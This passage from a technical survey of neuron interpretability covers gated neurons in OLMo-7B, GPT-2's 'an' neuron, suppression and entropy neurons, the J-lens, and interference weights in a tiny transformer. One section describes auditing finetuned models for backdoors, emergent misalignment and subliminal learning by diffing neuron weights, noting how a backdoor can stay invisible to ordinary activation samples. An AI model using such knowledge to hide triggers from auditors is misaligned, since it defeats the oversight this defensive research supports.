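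Tuomi did not test OLMo, and most of Tuomi's measurements come from middle layers, whereas the "again" neuron is in the last one. The neuron would also have to be an exception, because the shared direction holds most gates below zero in the models Tuomi studied, but this neuron's gate is positive on at least 67.7 percent of tokens. A shared direction is still the most obvious explanation for the neuron's signs. Multiplying w_gate and w_in each by the average input to OLMo's last layer would test this explanation.

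### Where "again" turned up

Unexpectedly, the interpretable cases were those where both dot products are negative. In the strongest examples, "again" is often the correct next token, or at least a plausible one. Many of these examples occur on the word "once", as in "once again". The model already ranks "again" highly in these cases, and the neuron raises it further.

The largest of these activations is only 1.58, compared with extremes of 3.48 when both dot products are positive and −5.12 when only the gate is positive. They are small because Swish never falls below about −0.28, so a negative gate can multiply the linear input by at most 0.28 in size. To reach 1.58, w_in·x has to be −5.7 or lower. The gate also has to be only slightly negative, because Swish approaches zero as its input becomes more negative. When the gate and linear input are both −6, the activation is just 0.09. So a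 stream that matched "again" very strongly on both vectors would barely activate the neuron, and the boost happens only when the match with the gate vector is weak.

A list of the neuron's largest activations would have missed this. Older tools record the top positive activations and sometimes the most negative ones. For this neuron, those come from tokens such as "door", followed by "often", and the end of "volcanoes", followed by "body". A ReLU gate would output zero in all the "again" cases. Researchers have often treated smooth curves such as Swish and GELU as nearly the same as ReLU. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (2026) also disputes this, citing a small group of neurons that respond very differently to similar inputs and actively use the negative region.

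The "again" examples are stronger evidence than a theme in top examples usually is, because the word "again" had been read from the weights before anyone looked at the examples. An unrelated set of texts is unlikely to match a word chosen in advance, whereas a theme found only in the examples is weak evidence by itself, as the BERT study showed. The weights did not indicate which of the four combinations would contain the word.

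The share of cases that concern "again" is also smaller than 17.34 percent. That figure is about 3.5 million tokens, and "again" is not a plausible next word as often as one token in six. GLUScope displays only the 16 strongest examples for each category, so the pattern describes the strongest activations in this group. Most of the 3.5 million tokens probably have activations near zero and no connection with the word.

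Gerstner and Schütze suggest that in the common case, with a positive gate and a negative linear input, the neuron helps the model predict "meanwhile" or "instead" rather than the similar word "again". When both are positive, they suggest that superposition sometimes makes the residual stream drift towards "minus again" for unrelated reasons, and that the neuron corrects the drift, which would reduce interference. They offer both only as possible interpretations. Removing the neuron and seeing which predictions get worse would test them.

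The class label, "depletion", is more accurate than the sign prediction. It correctly describes the neuron's effect on the direction of w_in whenever the gate is positive, which is between 68 and 83 percent of the time. When the gate is negative, the neuron instead adds to whatever w_in detects. These activations are small, so depletion accounts for most of the neuron's output, but they include the only examples that clearly concern "again".

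The wrong sign also affects another label, which classes neurons as prediction neurons if they promote a specific set of tokens and suppression neurons if they demote one. A gated neuron can do either, so Gerstner and Schütze used the cosine between w_gate and w_in to guess the usual sign of its activation, though they called this guess not very trustworthy. They counted 1,319 prediction neurons and 410 suppression neurons in OLMo-7B. By this rule the "again" neuron promotes "again", but it subtracts "again" on at least 67.7 percent of tokens.

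### Five other neurons

Gerstner and Schütze examined one neuron from each class in OLMo-7B. We can again guess the sign of a neuron's activation from the cosine between its w_gate and w_in. The published extreme activations are only a rough check on this guess, because the sign of a neuron's largest activation may not be its most common sign.

| Neuron | Class | Cosine of w_gate and w_in | Largest positive | Largest negative | Word it promotes or suppresses |
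|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | Enrichment | 0.53 | 13.75 | −2.25 | "review" |
| 28.9766 | Conditional enrichment | 0.48 | 18.63 | −3.66 | "well" |
| 31.9634 | Depletion | 0.72 | 3.48 | −5.12 | "again" |
| 29.10900 | Conditional depletion | 0.50 | 12.79 | −2.18 | "these" |
| 30.10972 | Proportional change | −0.45 | 2.67 | −6.14 | "when" |
| 29.4180 | Orthogonal output | −0.03 | 14.41 | −2.31 | "there" |

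The last neuron's cosine is too close to zero to suggest a sign. In four of the other five neurons, the larger extreme has the sign that the cosine suggests. The exception is the "again" neuron, which has the highest cosine of the six.

The enrichment neurons are the easiest to read. Neuron 28.4737 activates most strongly on the line break after the description of an e-book, where a review often follows. Neuron 28.9766 is a case of double checking and activates most strongly on "Oh" just before ", well". The orthogonal output neuron also behaves much as its weights suggest. Its input vectors match words such as "here" and "therein", its output vector matches "there", and it activates most strongly on "here or".

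The other two neurons need more interpretation. Neuron 29.10900 promotes "these" when the stream contains "today" or "nowadays" but not "these" itself, which fits the phrase "these days". Its top example is a sentence about how quickly social media tools change. Neuron 30.10972 promotes "when" if "when" is absent and other words about time are present. It activates most strongly on "at" in "puts you on multiple webpages at as soon as". Gerstner and Schütze suspect that the original had "at once" and that a program replaced "once" with a synonym. They think OLMo may have seen another version of the text with "at when". If they are right, the neuron's largest activation in 20 million tokens reflects an oddity of the training data that nobody could have worked out from the weights.

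These six neurons are a favourable sample because Gerstner and Schütze chose them from the neurons whose output vectors most sharply single out a few tokens, and all six are in the last four layers. They acknowledge that this could be seen as cherry-picking and that the readings may not carry over to polysemantic neurons or to earlier layers. They also warn against using a cosine to measure how similar two meanings are, because nearly perpendicular vectors can share a meaning and similar vectors can stand for different things.

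The test is now easier to repeat on more models because Gerstner has added activation data for Gemma-2-2B to the published data for all 352,256 neurons of OLMo-7B. However, GLUScope cannot directly handle mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their neurons on each token.

### Open gates and weakening neurons

*GLUScope* reports a strong negative correlation, across the whole OLMo model, between the cosine of w_in and w_out and how often a neuron's gate is positive, so depletion neurons tend to have open gates and enrichment neurons tend to have closed ones. The "again" neuron fits this pattern well, with a cosine of −0.85 and a gate that is usually open.

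Evenly spread inputs could not produce such a correlation, because every gate would be positive exactly half the time. Training must have arranged the weights in relation to the directions that inputs share. Someone reading weights can use the correlation to guess from two vectors how often a third will have a positive dot product with the input, but Gerstner and Schütze had to run the model on text to discover the correlation.

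Negative gate values also complicate the claim that earlier layers enrich and later layers deplete. When a gate is negative, enrichment and depletion swap, so an enrichment neuron whose gate is usually negative weakly depletes on most tokens. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) measured how each neuron's output relates to the input changes that raise its activation, averaged over real text. In the largest of the ungated models they trained themselves, 83 percent of neurons have outputs that oppose those changes, compared with half before training.

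Oh and colleagues also measured OLMo-1B, a smaller gated relative of OLMo-7B. In every layer except the last, the 16 most strongly coupled neurons mostly write outputs that oppose what excites them. In Gerstner and Schütze's weight analysis of the same model, however, the typical neuron in the early-middle layers falls on the enrichment side. The two results cover different sets of neurons, but closed gates could explain much of the difference. Oh and colleagues warn that a gate with a negative average can make the relation in the weights differ from the one measured on text.

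Gerstner, AlQuabeh, Inui and Schütze extended this work in *Weakening neurons* (2026). Oh and colleagues summarise its method as sorting gated neurons into strengthening and weakening ones, which roughly correspond to the earlier enrichment and depletion neurons. The method uses the same cosine, but compares each neuron's own pair of vectors with mismatched pairs instead of relying only on a fixed threshold. The subtitle of an earlier version, from 2025, refers to the "outsize influence" of weakening neurons. If that is right, depletion neurons matter far more than one would expect from their number, since the two depletion classes contain fewer than 4 percent of the neurons in OLMo-7B.

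## Neurons read from what they write, from "an" in GPT-2 to "John" in Llama

Reading the output vector of the "again" neuron gave the right word, even though its input vectors suggested the wrong sign for most of its activations. Output weights are often easier to read than input weights because they translate into scores for tokens. But they describe the neuron's effect, so using them to predict when it fires requires assuming that training made it fire where that effect helps.

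### From output weights to tokens

Multiplying the unembedding matrix W_U by a neuron's output vector gives one number for every token in the vocabulary:

u = W_U w_out

Each entry is the neuron's direct effect on one token's logit, again leaving aside the final normalisation. Here is a small example with a two-dimensional stream, three tokens and w_out = (0.5, 1):

| Token | Unembedding vector | Entry in u | Change in logit at activation 2 |
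|---|---|---|---|
| "an" | (1, 2) | 2.5 | +5 |
| "the" | (1, 0) | 0.5 | +1 |
| "a" | (1, −1) | −0.5 | −1 |

Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The first entry of w_out adds 0.5 to all three tokens, so it has no effect on their probabilities, though it makes the neuron seem to promote "the" a little. The neuron also raises the logit of "an" by 6 relative to "a", which multiplies the odds of "an" against "a" by about 400.

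The model's loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If a neuron's output goes straight to the logits, a small increase in its activation changes the loss at the rate

(average of u over the model's predictions) − (entry of u for the actual next token)

Suppose the model gives "an" 20 percent, "the" 20 percent and "a" 60 percent. The average of u is then 0.3. If "an" comes next, the rate is 0.3 − 2.5 = −2.2, so more activation lowers the loss. If "a" comes next, the rate is +0.8, so more activation raises the loss. A neuron that promotes "an" should therefore fire where "an" is more likely than the rest of the model predicts.

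### Comparing outputs with triggers

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) reported the first large test of this prediction. It described each neuron as a memory with a key and a value. The key is the neuron's input vector, which detects a pattern in the text, and the value is its output vector, which should favour the tokens that tend to follow that pattern.

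Their model had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons and was trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they searched the training text for the passage that activated it most strongly and noted the next token. They checked whether the neuron's output weights also ranked that token highest. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. From layer 11, the share of neurons that matched rose quickly, to as much as 3.5 percent, or about 140 neurons in a layer.

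The 3.5 percent match rate is far above the 0.0004 percent expected from picking a token at random from the vocabulary, but that baseline is too easy to beat because some tokens are much more common than others. A neuron whose top token is "the" will match a fair number of passages by luck. A fairer comparison would pair each neuron's top token with the strongest passage of some other neuron in its layer. On the other hand, requiring an exact match on one passage is strict, since a neuron that ranks the right token third out of 270,000 counts as a failure. Geva and colleagues found that the correct token also moved up the neurons' rankings in the later layers.

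They then took the 100 neurons whose output weights favoured a single token most sharply, 97 of them in layers 11 to 16, and looked at the 50 strongest passages for each. For 46 of the neurons, at least one passage was followed by the predicted token. Some matched far more often than others:

| Top token from the output weights | Strongest passages followed by it | Example of such a passage |
|---|---|---|
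| "part" | 92% | "owing in large" |
| "line" | 84% | "one ship of the" |
| "each" | 68% | "bees and wasps resemble" |
| "played" | 16% | A description of a film character and an opening bracket |
| "jail" | 4% | "sentenced to twenty days in" |

The two best matches are set phrases, where the next word is almost certain. For the other 54 neurons, none of the 50 passages had the predicted continuation, although these were the sharpest readings in the model.

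One reason is that a layer's output combines the effects of many neurons. A typical passage activated between 10 and 50 percent of the neurons in a layer, or hundreds at a time. In at least 68 percent of cases, the top token of the layer's combined output was not the top token of any of its neurons. So a neuron that promotes "jail" might fire in many places where "jail" is a poor guess, if other neurons cancel the part of its output that doesn't fit.

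Geva and colleagues also took 160 of the neurons and asked people to look for patterns in the passages that activated each one. The readers found at least one pattern for every neuron. Given the BERT study, this is weak evidence. The token comparison is stronger because, as with "again", the weights fix the word in advance. Later work has kept the key-value description, including *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), whose title states its conclusion about these units.

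### The "an" neuron

To choose between "a" and "an", a model must anticipate the word that follows. In *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, Miller and Neo (2023) studied how GPT-2 does this. They struggled to find a prompt where the small version ranked "an" first, so they switched to GPT-2 Large, which still predicts "an" less often than it should.

They used two nearly identical prompts, one about an apple, where "an" should come next, and one about a lemon, where "a" should. With a method called activation patching, they ran the model on the apple prompt but replaced one component's activation with its activation from the lemon prompt. If the prediction shifts from "an" towards "a", that component carried part of the information. They found that one MLP neuron was crucial to the prediction.

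Miller and Neo then compared the neuron's weights with the token vectors and found that they matched "an". Since they had already found the neuron by its behaviour, its weights served as an independent check. The same comparison led them to other neurons that predict one specific token. They acknowledged that patching shows only what the neuron does on one pair of prompts, so they also examined its activation over a larger body of text.

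"Promotes 'an'" is a correct reading, but it doesn't answer Miller and Neo's original question. An earlier part of the model has to predict that a word like "apple" is coming, and they say they can't fully explain how. A reader can predict from the output weights that the neuron fires before words that start with a vowel sound, but only by also knowing English.

### Neurons that suppress

A neuron can also lower the scores of particular tokens. In their comparison of GPT-2 models trained from different starting points, Gurnee and colleagues sorted neurons by the shape of u:

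| Type | Shape of u | Example from GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A few related tokens far above the rest | Raises years from 1700 to 2050 |
| Suppression | A few related tokens far below the rest | Lowers tokens that contain an opening bracket |
| Partition | Two large groups pushed apart | Raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers the others |

Prediction neurons became more and more common after the middle of the model, until suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them at the very end. The pattern was the same in all five copies of GPT-2 medium and largely the same in five Pythia models.

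Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that suppress a set of tokens, such as years, fire far more often when the next token belongs to that set, though one might expect them to fire where such a token would be wrong. The researchers suspect that these neurons fire when a token from the set is plausible but not certain.

This makes sense given the formula for the loss. Suppose that years make up 1 percent of all tokens, and that in sentences like "The castle was rebuilt in" the earlier layers give a year a 60 percent chance when the true rate is 40 percent. Lowering the logits of all years by 0.81 corrects the prediction to 40 percent and reduces the average loss from 0.754 to 0.673. A suppression neuron that fires only in these sentences improves the model, even though a year follows 40 percent of its firings, 40 times the usual rate. Where a year is implausible, firing would barely reduce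 the loss.

So the list of tokens is a better guide to the subject of the text than to whether one of those tokens will appear. A neuron that raises the probability of years and a neuron that lowers it can fire in much the same sentences. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons of both kinds for the same set of tokens. They suggest that the model combines these neurons to get a more reliable estimate, because their errors are partly independent.

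Gurnee and colleagues also found a link between output weights and firing that involves no tokens. In GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and a small Pythia model, almost all the neurons that fire very often have output weights nearly opposite to their input weights. They listed this pattern as unexplained. It resembles the later finding in OLMo-7B that depletion neurons tend to have open gates.

### Effects that are missing from the token list

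The neuron with the smallest spread of logit effects in GPT-2 medium raises every token's logit by nearly the same amount, so it looks useless when judged by those effects. But its weights are among the largest in the model, and training penalised large weights, so it should have shrunk them if the neuron were useless.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the neuron acts through the final normalisation. It is in the last layer and writes a long vector almost perpendicular to the token vectors. This makes the stream longer, and normalisation then shrinks everything in it, including the parts that determine the logits. Smaller logits make the model less confident without changing the order of the tokens. For example, halving logits of 4, 2 and 0 changes the probabilities from 87, 12 and 2 percent to 67, 24 and 9 percent.

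To test this, they fixed the neuron's activation at increasingly high values and did the same for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. The normalisation factor rose sharply for this neuron, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They call it an entropy neuron because entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. In some cases a higher activation made the model more confident, so the description is incomplete.

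Other neurons write output that an attention head reads. A head is a part of an attention layer that determines which earlier tokens to take information from. Heads often put most of their attention on the first token of a text. In the median head of GPT-2 medium, that token's contribution is about 19 times smaller than the average for other tokens, so a head that attends only to it is nearly switched off. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied neurons' output vectors by the heads' weights to predict which neurons would switch off which heads. For one high-scoring pair, they then deleted the neuron's contribution from the head's input. The head attended less to the first token and its output grew, an effect that could be predicted from the weights but not from a list of tokens.

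### The J-lens

The original "logit lens" applies the unembedding matrix to a middle layer, skipping all later layers. Researchers have since built many variants, and *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) loosely defines a lens as anything that turns a model's activations into somewhat readable and "maybe causally relevant" output.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They designed it to pick out concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not the next token is one of them. For each layer, the procedure is:

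1. Run the model on many prompts.
2. At each token position, measure how a small change to the stream at this layer would change the final stream, at the same position and at later ones. The result is a matrix, the Jacobian.
3. Average these matrices over prompts and positions to get a single matrix J.
4. Multiply a vector from this layer by J, normalise the result, and apply the unembedding matrix.

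To read a neuron, one uses its output vector in step 4. *jspace-lenses*, an open replication, provides such matrices for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 32 layers and a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. Each matrix is an average over 1,000 prompts.

Suppose the token vectors are (1, 0) for "apple" and (0, 1) for "an", and an early neuron writes (1, 0). The direct reading is "apple". If later layers use "apple" to predict "an", J might turn (1, 0) into (0.2, 0.9), and the J-lens reading is mostly "an". Both readings are correct, because the direct reading describes what the neuron writes and the J-lens reading describes what later layers usually turn it into.

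"Usually" matters because J is an average. If later layers turn the neuron's output into support for "an" in half of all contexts and into equal opposition in the other half, the average is zero and the lens shows no effect. Noise can also corrupt the average, because some token positions contribute very noisy matrices, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey report in Anthropic's October *Circuits Updates*. A neuron's J-lens reading can therefore be wrong even if its weights were read correctly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's replacement, the J++ lens, sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a matrix for every cluster and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. It finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens does.

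### Moving a neuron's output to another layer

Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to answer several old objections to studying neurons. One was that each layer might represent concepts differently, so the same vector could mean "dog" in layer 10 and something else in layer 20. Geva and colleagues had suggested this might explain the poor agreement they found in early layers.

Shone and Dunlap tested the objection by removing neurons' outputs from their own layers and adding them at other layers. If every layer had its own code, a moved output would have a different effect or none. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

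This kind of test is easy to misjudge in either direction. Moving a vector from layer 10 to layer 20 bypasses all the units in between that would have read it, so its effect could change even if all the layers share one code. And if the neuron had little effect in its original place, moving its output will change little whatever code the layers use. The test is informative when removing the neuron's output changes the model's answer and adding that output at another layer restores the answer.

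The result can be right even though Geva and colleagues found almost no agreement before layer 11, because they counted a success only when the neuron's top token came next. A neuron that writes "fruit" before "an apple" fails that test, but "fruit" could mean the same thing in every layer. The models also differ greatly in size and age.

### One neuron, two Johns

Shone and Dunlap's main example is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One prompt asks about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper), and another asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both.

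"John" is at the negative end of the list when tokens are ranked by their dot product with this neuron's w_out, so a reader who listed only the tokens that w_out promotes would miss it. The neuron still promotes "John" because its activations are always negative when its gate is open, which means it subtracts w_out. For example, if the gate's dot product is 3, the linear input's is −2, and w_out has a dot product of −0.4 with the token vector for "John", then the activation is about −5.7. The neuron therefore raises the logit of "John" by 5.7 × 0.4 ≈ 2.3, which multiplies the odds of "John" by about ten. As with the "again" neuron, the minus sign is only a convention.

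An existing description of the neuron doesn't mention "John" either. It is the kind of description that Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) produced for every neuron in this model in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, using a language model they had finetuned for the task. On automated measures, their descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. But they describe when a neuron activates. The texts that precede "John" in the two prompts are about software and scripture, and neither has to contain the name. A description can be accurate about such texts and still omit the one thing they have in common for this neuron, which is that "John" comes next.

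The output reading does better here because it leads to a prediction that a list of topics would not. If the neuron's function is to add "John", it should also fire on questions about who sang with Paul McCartney or which American president followed Eisenhower. Such prompts would be a good test, although the neuron need not fire on all of them, since another neuron could supply "John" for the Beatles. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

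### Whether polysemanticity has gone away

The "John" neuron is polysemantic by the usual definition, since password crackers and Gospels seem unrelated. But its input is the residual stream rather than the text, and by layer 28 of 32 the stream may already lean towards "John" in both cases. If so, the neuron is responding to the same thing in both. One could check this by removing the "John" direction from the stream in each case and measuring how much the neuron's activation drops. If the activation barely changes, the neuron has two separate triggers that share an output.

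Shone and Dunlap report that cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once make up about 1 percent or fewer. This partly follows from how neurons work. A neuron only writes multiples of one vector, so it can add two concepts at once only if that vector, with the sign it has in that case, contains both. A neuron can still have two unrelated meanings. If w_out reads as "winter" and −w_out as "John", the neuron can add either concept, but never both at the same time.

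The figure is also a share of cases, not of neurons. If 5 percent of neurons added two unrelated concepts in a fifth of their cases and the rest never did, the total would still be 1 percent. The figure also depends on a judgment about which concepts are unrelated. Tigges and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by describing neurons mainly by their role in the network, and only secondarily by how similar the texts that activate them are.

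Still, the result is evidence against one version of superposition, in which networks pack unrelated concepts into neurons arbitrarily. If they did, many output vectors should be mixtures, and the mixtures should show up whenever the neurons fire. The neurons that are hardest to describe as adding one concept are probably in early layers, such as the Pythia neurons that fire on "social security" and many other phrases. Their output may not correspond to any word, and its meaning may depend on which other neurons are active. The description fits them much less naturally than it fits a neuron that adds "John" four layers from the end.

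The output weights don't show what triggers a neuron, but this matters less for some purposes. Someone who wants to know why the model answered "John" can use the output reading and ignore the mixture of topics. The triggers are still needed to find every situation in which the model will say "John".

### Finding hidden behaviour in a finetuned model

Triggers matter most when somebody has hidden them, as in a backdoor, which makes a model behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input. In Part 2 of their work, Shone and Dunlap looked for such behaviour by comparing each neuron of a finetuned model (one trained further on a smaller dataset) with the same neuron in the original model.

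They used models that researchers had deliberately trained to have one of three problems. Some had backdoors. Some had emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave much more widely. The rest had picked up a trait through subliminal learning, meaning they learned it from another model's output even though that output seemed unrelated to the trait.

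Suppose finetuning changes a neuron's input weights by a vector d. If d is perpendicular to nearly all ordinary inputs but has a dot product of 4 with the residual stream after the secret phrase, the neuron will behave as before on any sample of text that lacks the phrase, and no list of top-activating examples from such text would reveal the change. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives d, and its direction is a clue to the phrase.

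Shone and Dunlap found the neurons behind the trained behaviour and built auditing methods that find that behaviour from the weights. They report that neurons help an auditor discover hidden behaviours. They also conclude that finetuning reuses neurons' existing functions, which makes the comparison much easier to read. If a neuron keeps its function, its old label still applies, and the auditor has to explain only why it now fires in different places, rather than interpret it from scratch.

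The comparison needs a copy of the model from before finetuning, which someone outside the company that trained it may not have. It would also miss a behaviour the original model already had, because subtracting the weights removes everything the two models share.

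## The word ending "IN" and other misleading connections in a one-layer transformer

A network's largest weights don't always matter most, although people who read a network from its weights tend to assume so and start there. In the model studied in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), the largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes the word ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The weight slightly changes the model's output whenever "IN" appears, and always makes the prediction worse. It is an interference weight, a connection that exists only because features share dimensions.

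### A hundred copying circuits in twenty dimensions

Interference weights are easiest to study in a network whose correct weights are obvious. The 2025 note on the subject by Olah and colleagues uses a network from *Toy Models of Superposition*:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The input x is a list of 100 features, each present 2 percent of the time. The matrix W compresses them into 20 dimensions, and Wᵀ expands the result to 100 outputs. Elhage and colleagues used networks like this to study how features are stored. Olah and colleagues treat the network as 100 circuits, each meant to copy one input to the matching output. The virtual weights are the entries of U = WᵀW. With enough dimensions, U would have a 1 in each of its 100 diagonal entries, which do the copying, and a 0 in each of the other 9,900.

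Twenty dimensions are too few to copy all 100 words without creating unwanted weights between different words. Each entry of U is the dot product of two directions in a 20-dimensional space, so U has a rank of at most 20. If the 100 copying weights all equal 1, the squares of all the entries must add up to at least 100²/20 = 500. The copying weights account for 100 of that, which leaves at least 400 for the 9,900 entries that should be zero. Their typical size is at least √(400/9,900), or about 0.2. Training can rearrange these unwanted weights, but it can't remove them without weakening the copying weights.

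Olah and colleagues give two main definitions of interference. In the first, interference is the difference between the observed weights and the ideal ones. In the second, a weight is real if setting it alone to zero raises the loss, and it is interference if the loss falls or stays the same. The definitions can disagree. If the ideal weight is 1 and the network learned 0.7, the first definition counts −0.3 as interference, while the second counts the whole 0.7 as real, because removing it would ruin the copy. Turner and colleagues use the second definition in their language model.

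Retraining the network from a different random starting point (seed) also separates the two kinds of weight. When Olah and colleagues plotted the weights of two such networks against each other, the real weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The real weights recur because the data determine which input belongs with which output. The interference weights depend on how the network arranges 100 directions in 20 dimensions, and many arrangements work about equally well.

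However, this comparison relies on the features being independent. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, varied how often features in a small network occurred together. Networks trained from different seeds arranged independent features at arbitrary angles, but their arrangements of strongly correlated features were nearly identical, and so was the interference. In image classifiers, the pattern of overlaps between classes also had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 across seeds. A weight that reappears in a retrained model could therefore still be interference.

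Correlated features also make it harder to distinguish real weights from interference weights. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a network of the same form to record which of 10,000 common words appear in passages from Wikipedia. The words had to share dimensions, but the network often arranged them so that the overlaps were useful. For example, "December" adds to the output for "Christmas", which is often right because the two words tend to appear together. This weight is interference under the first definition, because a network with a dimension for every word would not need it, but real under the second, because removing it from the smaller network would increase the loss.

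In the copying network, the real weights are mostly larger than the interference weights, so a reader could find them by size. Olah and colleagues had seen much more overlap in size in a language model, so they built a harder example. It has 128 features in 16 dimensions and must reproduce about 200 random connections, out of 16,384 possible ones, instead of simple copies. The ideal sizes of these real connections range from 0 to 1, so many real weights are smaller than many interference weights.

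### From 2.9 million parameters to 331 million weights

Turner and colleagues looked for the same thing in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and computer code. The model has four attention heads, 1,024 ReLU neurons and a 256-dimensional residual stream. It has no normalisation, so its virtual weights are exact, without the variable scaling that complicates them in other models.

Neurons can be polysemantic, so the team replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a wider layer trained to imitate it while keeping only a few units active at once. The transcoder has 4,096 units, which the paper calls features. Its imitation is imperfect, so the team added the remaining error back at every token but left it out of their measurements.

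They then multiplied out all the connections between inputs, transcoder units and logits. The inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions in the text, and there is one logit for each token.

| Connection | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Inputs to logits | 21.0 |
| Inputs to transcoder units | 21.0 |
| Transcoder units to logits | 16.8 |
| Inputs to logits, through attention | 83.9 |
| Inputs to transcoder units, through attention | 83.9 |
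| Pairs of inputs, setting where attention goes | 104.9 |
| Total | 331.4 |

The rows that involve attention are large because each of the four heads has its own set of weights. Expanding the model this way makes it more than 100 times larger, but the weights can't vary independently. For example, all 21 million direct weights from inputs to logits pass through the same 256 dimensions.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

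Turner and colleagues gave the weights two scores. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a is the list of changes that the weight makes to the logits at one token position. Var_p(a) is the variance of those changes, with each token weighted by its predicted probability p, and E is the average over a large body of text. The formula uses the variance because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged. The formula comes from the Fisher information of the output probabilities and approximates the KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) between the outputs with and without the weight.

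For a weight w that leads directly to one logit, the formula becomes

½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)]

where s is the activation of the source (for a token, 1 if it is present and 0 if not) and p is now the probability of the target token. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if its target is never likely when its source is present.

Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when a weight is removed, so a positive value means that the weight improves predictions. For a weight that leads directly to one logit, removing it changes the loss at one position by

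log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw)))

plus sw if the target token actually comes next.

Suppose a token that occurs at one position in 1,000 has a large weight to an implausible token and a smaller weight to a plausible one. Both weights are in nats, the unit of loss based on natural logarithms.

| | Implausible target | Plausible target |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | 1 |
| Target's probability when the source is present | 0.01% | 20% |
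| Share of those cases where the target comes next | 0% | 20% |
| Effectiveness | 0.00000045 | 0.00008 |
| Helpfulness | −0.000000095 | 0.000065 |

The smaller weight is nearly 180 times as effective. It makes the prediction worse in four cases out of five, but the gains in the remaining cases outweigh the losses. Turner and colleagues found that a weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so establishing which effect is greater takes a lot of text. They estimated effectiveness for all 331 million weights using about 537 million tokens, but measured helpfulness only for their worked examples and random samples.

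### "IN" and "utions"

The "IN" example comes from ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter. The training text includes some paper titles in capitals, and the model correctly predicts the final "E" after "IN". Turner and colleagues split this prediction into three paths. The direct path, from the current token and its position, most favours " Mrs". Attention most favours "ely", and the MLP layer most favours "ATION", which would give ACETYLCHOLINATION. No path ranks "E" first, but "E" is the only continuation that all three score fairly highly.

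The largest direct weight from the token "IN" is to "utions". This weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths lower the score of "utions" enough to keep it unlikely. If training could adjust this weight separately, it would only reduce the weight, since "utions" is wrong every time "IN" appears. But the weight is the dot product of the vectors for "IN" and "utions", and each vector also determines thousands of other weights. The team infers that the weight is a side effect of superposition. More training might have shrunk it, since the model's loss was still falling when training stopped.

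Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness gives a much better reading. "T" comes first and "E" second, and the other top entries are upper-case endings that sound plausible after "IN". Both ends of these connections are tokens, so a bad label or a flaw in the transcoder can't explain why the original list was misleading.

For this token, weight size also exaggerates the importance of ordinary weights. The median weight is about a third of the largest, but the median effectiveness is one ten-thousandth of the maximum.

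### Units for Chinese and French

Large weights can also be the right ones to read. One transcoder unit deals with Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its most negative weights suppress tokens such as " European" and " fran". Sorting the weights by effectiveness rather than size barely changes the list.

Another unit responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights promote tokens in Arabic script, and these weights either make predictions worse or have almost no effect. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic-script ones down the list, but some of the weights near the top still make predictions worse.

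A reader can't tell from the sizes of the weights which of these two units to trust. Someone who knows that the second unit responds to French would be suspicious of the Arabic tokens, but that knowledge comes from running the model on text. Even then, an odd connection might reflect a pattern in the data that the reader doesn't know about.

### A unit that fires on newlines

A unit's input weights can mislead in a different way. Turner and colleagues examined a unit that fires strongly only on newline tokens and weakly on some other whitespace. Its 50 strongest activations all occur in repeated declarations, which are common in Java and similar languages. The unit promotes newlines and other whitespace as the next token.

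A reader would have trouble working this out from the unit's input weights. The largest positive weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that the unit fires at particular distances from the start. The newline token has only a weak positive weight, and the other whitespace tokens have the most negative weights.

The position weights are nearly irrelevant. Position affects the unit both directly and through attention, but the two contributions almost cancel. When one rises by 1, the other falls by about 0.99 on average. Their sum is almost constant and supplies at most about 30 percent of the input the unit needs to fire. Both sets of position weights describe real connections, but reading either set alone would be misleading.

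The input that makes the unit fire comes from attention to earlier tokens typical of code, such as "public" and ");". Newlines and other whitespace receive similar amounts of it, and the negative direct weights then keep the unit from firing strongly on the other whitespace. Suppose the unit needs a total of 3 to fire:

| Current token | Input from attention | Direct weight | Total | Does it fire? |
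|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newline in code | 4 | 0.2 | 4.2 | Yes |
| Space in code | 4 | −3 | 1 | No |
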